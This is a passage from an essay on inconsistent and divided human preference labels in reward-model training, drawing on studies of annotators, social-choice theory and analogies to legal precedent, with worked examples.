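Ghafouri and colleagues looked for the same thing in PRISM, where people rate replies from 1 to 100. They found 683 cases in which one person had rated two nearly identical exchanges, and in 20% of these the scores differed by at least 15 points. They also examined 44 cases in which the exchanges were identical and the scores still differed that much, and classed 25 of them as non-attitudes. One participant rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

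The researchers classed another 14 as constructed preferences, views that people form on the spot from whatever seems important at the time. One participant rated a non-committal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and later 54. The answer may have seemed balanced the first time and evasive the next. The researchers made these classifications themselves, and a tired participant could have produced either pattern.

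A widely repeated figure from their paper, 18.6%, comes from a different dataset, PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were. It is the share of prompts for which the majority's verdict on whether the prompt was harmful flipped when the researchers removed the more inconsistent raters. PluriHarms raters did not choose between two responses, so the figure does not measure how many preference labels would flip. Removing raters at random would also flip some close verdicts.

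The more consistent raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average, so the inconsistency did not simply cancel out. Ghafouri and colleagues take this to mean that inconsistent raters are more permissive. The gap could partly be an effect of the scale, since someone who rates everything near 100 has little room to contradict herself. They leave open whether removing inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model. They also found no characteristic, such as age or politics, that would let a developer screen them out beforehand.

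Critics of this work can reply that a person who picks one response in 75% of contexts has a weak preference, and that training on it is reasonable. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for constructed preferences. They object that a reward model treats ratings of 10, 50 and 100 for a greeting in the same way as these preferences, although such ratings show nothing about what the person values.

### What pooling hides

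Suppose 100 annotators compare a detailed answer with a short one. In one version, 60 of them always want detail and 40 always want brevity. In another, all 100 are unsure, and each has a 60% chance of picking the detailed answer. Both versions produce about 60 labels for detail and 40 for brevity, and a Bradley-Terry model fits both with the same score gap:

gap = log(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41

Two different annotators agree 52% of the time in both versions, so measuring agreement between annotators doesn't distinguish the versions. Asking the same annotators again does, because everyone repeats their choice in the version with two firm groups, while only 52% do in the other. Ghafouri and colleagues note that the most widely used preference datasets rarely include items repeated for the same annotator.

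If everyone is unsure, either answer will do, but if two groups firmly prefer different answers, the model should find out which one the user wants. In both cases, training would instead make the detailed answer about 58 times as likely as the short one, under the same assumptions as for the two Paris answers.

A reward model could in principle show that a pair is divisive by giving its two responses similar scores. Zhang and colleagues tested whether the size of the gap between scores distinguishes pairs with strong preferences on both sides from pairs on which annotators agree. Ordinary reward models had an AUC between 0.40 and 0.49, slightly worse than guessing. Training on every individual label instead of the majority's choice did not help, and the models gave divisive pairs about as large a gap as the others.

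Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, explain what a reward model learns from mixed labels like these. They use "hidden context" for anything that affects an annotator's choice but that the reward model doesn't receive, such as who the annotator is or which instructions she had. They prove that, with unlimited labels on randomly chosen pairs, a sufficiently flexible Bradley-Terry model ranks responses by their Borda count, a voting rule from the eighteenth century:

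Borda count of A = average, over all the responses, of the probability that annotators prefer A

This can produce a winner that most people would vote against. Suppose a question about ibuprofen has three possible responses: a short answer, a long answer and a refusal. Sixty percent of the annotators rank them in that order. The other 40% consider a short answer about medicine careless, so they rank the long answer first, the refusal second and the short answer last.

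| Response | Against the short answer | Against the long answer | Against the refusal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Long answer | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Refusal | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Annotators prefer the short answer to each alternative by 60 to 40, but the long answer has the higher average share of votes. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these percentages scores the long answer 0.31 above the short one, so it predicts that 58% of annotators would choose the long answer over the short one, but only 40% do. If the developers had left the refusal out of the data, the model would have scored the short answer higher.

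The majority could give the short answer the highest average by lying. If its members claimed to prefer the refusal to the long answer, the averages would be 60% for the short answer, 50% for the refusal and 40% for the long answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators therefore have an incentive to misreport their preferences, though annotators who don't know what else is in the dataset would find this hard to exploit.

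Pooling also leaves out how much a choice matters to each person. In the researchers' example, a chatbot advises students on paying for college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Suppose 80% of users are well off and lose 1 point of benefit from reading about the grant, while the other 20% gain 10. Mentioning it gives an average benefit of 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points, yet 80% of the labels come from users who prefer answers without it.

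Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover such averages from comparisons alone. They also warn that giving more weight to strong feelings favours whoever holds the most extreme views.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) concludes that any method of training on preferences amounts to a rule for collective decisions, whether or not its developers meant to choose one. Legislators argue over a voting rule before they use it, but RLHF's developers got theirs along with a formula for fitting scores.

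### Keeping the spread of opinion

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that a reward model should give each response a spread of possible scores. One version learns a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each response:

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z. The model predicts a 60 to 40 split when the fraction in brackets is about 0.25. The means could be 0.25 apart with a combined spread of 1, or 2.5 apart with a combined spread of 10. Both fit a single pair equally well, so telling them apart requires comparisons of responses across many pairs.

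The researchers tested the idea on Anthropic's data, which mixes labels for helpfulness with labels for harmlessness. The model's training data did not include which question each annotator had answered. For models trained only on the helpfulness labels, differences between the responses explained 89% of the variation in scores. The figure was 77% for harmlessness and 53% for the mixture, so the method had detected the hidden difference in instructions.

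It also made the reward model safer. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixture preferred the harmful response for 25.1% of a set of jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a model into misbehaving. Another version of the new method learns a probability for each of several score levels. When the researchers judged each response by the bottom 1% of its predicted scores, the rate fell to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%.

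Zhang and colleagues improved on this method by adding ties and annotators' grades, such as "slightly" or "significantly" better. Grades help because two groups that firmly disagree will both report strong preferences, whereas unsure annotators will mostly report weak ones. Their method detected divisive pairs with an AUC of 0.615 on MultiPref and 0.582 on HelpSteer2, better than an ordinary reward model but still not very good. Bai and colleagues had collected such grades, but dropped the comparisons with the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally.

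### How courts handle conflicting decisions

In 1929, a Scottish appeal court ruled against people who said they had found a dead mouse in their ginger beer. When Mrs Donoghue brought a similar case, *Donoghue v Stevenson*, the first judge let it go ahead. The appeal court followed its earlier decision and stopped her case, but the House of Lords reversed that ruling. The appeal court had treated like cases alike, but the House of Lords decided that it had been treating them wrongly.

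Developers can also measure agreement and repeat items to check whether annotators treat like cases alike. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits for annotators whose standards drift. These checks evaluate the annotators but don't change their labels. An annotator doesn't normally see how someone else decided a similar pair, so she can't follow that decision or explain why she departs from it.

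The hierarchy of courts can also settle conflicts between precedents. *When Precedents Clash* sets out when the courts' ranks and the dates of their decisions are enough to determine which of several conflicting precedents governs. In labelling, gold-standard labels are something like the decisions of a highest court, but only for the pairs used to test annotators. All other labels have equal rank in ordinary training, whoever gave them.

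The losing side in a court case can appeal to a higher court. The nearest practice in labelling is adjudication, in which a senior reviewer settles a disagreement between annotators. But labelling has no losing side to demand a review, so a bad label stays in the data unless someone happens to check it. Developers more often collect several labels and keep the most common one. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, using the most common of three labels raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%.

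The two judges who voted against Mrs Donoghue published their reasons, as judges in the minority usually do in common-law countries. A dissent isn't binding, but a later court can adopt its reasoning. In *Candler v Crane, Christmas & Co.* (1951), the English Court of Appeal held that accountants owed no duty of care to an investor who had relied on their careless figures. Lord Justice Denning dissented, and the House of Lords endorsed his view in *Hedley Byrne v Heller* in 1963.

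Developers can preserve minority choices by publishing every annotator's label. NVIDIA at first released only combined scores for HelpSteer2 and left out the samples with high disagreement. Zhang and colleagues later published the individual scores, including those for the omitted samples. Researchers can now see that an annotator disagreed with the majority, but without her reasons they have little that could persuade them she was right.

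Relabelling is the closest practice to overruling, as when Movva and colleagues reversed 1,000 votes against refusals. It is faster, since nobody has to wait for a suitable lawsuit. But a developer can relabel privately and without giving reasons. It can also change its guidelines and keep the labels made under the old ones. The reward model is then trained on both old and new labels, as if a court had overruled a precedent but continued to give it full weight.

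Comparing what annotators do with what courts are supposed to do makes courts look more consistent than they are. In a 1974 study in New York, Connecticut and Vermont, 50 federal judges passed sentence on the same case files. For one man convicted of extortion, the sentences ranged from three years in prison to twenty. Judges can be as inconsistent as annotators on questions that the law leaves to their discretion, and most preference labels involve similar discretion.

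### Reasoning from precedents that contradict each other

Horty's reason model allows a new decision only if the whole set of decisions stays consistent. If the existing precedents already contradict each other, no new decision can meet that condition, so the model would forbid every decision. Canavotto, in *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases* (2022), develops a solution that Horty had suggested.

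As before, each decision ranks its reason above the opposing reasons that were present in the case. A set of precedents Γ is inconsistent if, for some reasons U and V,

U < V according to one decision in Γ, and V < U according to another.

Let inc(Γ) be the set of all such contradictions. Canavotto's rule is that a court may make a new decision d exactly when

inc(Γ ∪ {d}) ⊆ inc(Γ)

The court must not add new contradictions, but it doesn't have to repair old ones. She proves that this rule always leaves the court at least one permitted decision and never requires it to decide for both sides at once.

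She also gives an easier way to apply the rule. A past decision is a "defeater" of a new decision if it went the other way and each decision's reason was present in the other case. It is a "supporter" if it went the same way for a reason that the new decision also gives, and the losing side now has no factor that it lacked then. The rule forbids a new decision only if that decision has a defeater and no supporter.

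Suppose two annotators compare the same two responses about ibuprofen. One picks response A because it is accurate, and the other picks response B because it is short. In a new pair, A is accurate and also refers the user to a doctor, while B is again short.

In the new case, a decision for B has a defeater, because the annotator who picked A preferred accuracy to brevity. It has no supporter, because A now has a factor, the referral, that it lacked when B won. A decision for A has a supporter. The two annotators' decisions therefore require A to win the new case, even though they contradicted each other.

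With the six factors of the earlier ibuprofen example, each of these decisions would settle 8 of the 64 combinations on its own. Together they would settle 14, seven for each side. The contradiction would leave open only the combination that the annotators disagreed about. If all six factors had been present in the original pair, the same two reasons would have left 16 combinations open.

A Bradley-Terry model learns much less from the same two labels. They pull the score gap between the responses towards zero, and how the model handles a referral depends on its other training. But Canavotto's rule, like Horty's models, needs factors sorted by the side they support, and a raw label doesn't include them.

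The rule would also work poorly with the amount of disagreement in real preference data. A computer could apply it, since checking a new decision takes at most p + 2q comparisons, where p is the number of past decisions for the other side and q the number for the same side. But if annotators had decided thousands of pairs both ways, many new decisions would have a supporter whichever side won, and the rule would forbid very little. When a conflict leaves both outcomes open, Canavotto suggests preferring a decision with fewer defeaters and at least as many supporters. The court would then be counting votes again, though only from cases that bear on the new one.

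### Whether annotators should be consistent

The usual argument for consistency is equal treatment. If two people ask the same question about ibuprofen and only one gets a warning, the other can reasonably complain, especially if the difference comes from which annotator happened to label a similar pair. Consistency also lets people predict what a model will do. A clinic that wants to use an assistant needs to know how it handles questions about doses, even if the clinic would have chosen a slightly different policy.

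A developer can acknowledge that annotators disagree and still have a consistent policy. The policy might be to ask what the user means when a request is ambiguous and to refuse when some annotators consider it dangerous. Zhang and colleagues found that automatic evaluation penalises such policies. They read the 50 prompts in the WildBench benchmark that their method rated most divisive. Whenever one model complied and another refused, the benchmark's judge preferred the one that complied. Responses that asked for clarification lost in five of six cases.

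*Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) argues against consistency on the grounds that pooling annotators' judgments can erase legitimate answers. One example is the year of Malaysia's independence. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, but Malaysia, which also included Sabah and Sarawak, dates from 1963. An annotator could reasonably accept either year, but a reward model that learns to prefer 1957 scores 1963 lower.

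Chua and colleagues asked 20 Malaysians to judge three responses to each of 107 prompts. Three people judged each response, and participants could accept as many responses as they liked. For 79% of the prompts, at least two responses had majority support. Chua and colleagues take this as evidence that picking a single winner hides other valid answers.

The figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Participants accepted 65% of all responses, and if they had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more majority-approved responses. The study does show that people often find several answers acceptable when they are able to say so, and a forced choice between two responses cannot record this. The reasons participants wrote are better evidence of legitimate differences, since some appealed to local or cultural considerations.

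Majority rule is also harder to justify when the same people always lose. Coyne notes that people in the minority have more reason to accept a vote if there are many votes on different issues, because they can expect to win some. A group that disagrees with most annotators on nearly everything can't expect this.

A defender of precedent can reply that courts need to be consistent only within one jurisdiction. A pedestrian who is 10% to blame for an accident generally recovers nothing from the driver in Maryland, but in Pennsylvania she can recover 90% of her losses. Each state is consistent because it applies its own rule to everyone. A developer could do the same by keeping separate collections of judgements for separate communities, as case law grounding did for different Reddit forums. The community would then no longer be what Siththaranjan and colleagues call hidden context, because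 the developer would specify whose judgements the model applies.

This answers much of the objection, but a chatbot's users aren't already divided into jurisdictions. Courts mostly apply the law of the place where something happened, and the people there can vote to change it. A developer would have to decide whether to group a user by her country, religion, profession or age, and each may give a different answer. People within a group also disagree. Chua and colleagues cite a 2024 survey of young Malaysians in which 49% favoured keeping special privileges for the ethnic groups known as Bumiputera and 48% favoured equal treatment. Among Malay respondents, 73% supported the privileges, so a model that gave every Malay user the majority's view would misjudge more than a quarter of them.

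In law, a local jurisdiction's authority is limited because a national constitution can override its rules. Similarly, a shared body of precedent should govern questions about drug interactions, which are the same in every community. Other questions may not need separate local answers. Asked when Malaysia became independent, a model could answer 1957 in Kuala Lumpur and 1963 in Sabah, following what most people in each place might prefer, but it could also give everyone both dates and explain the difference.
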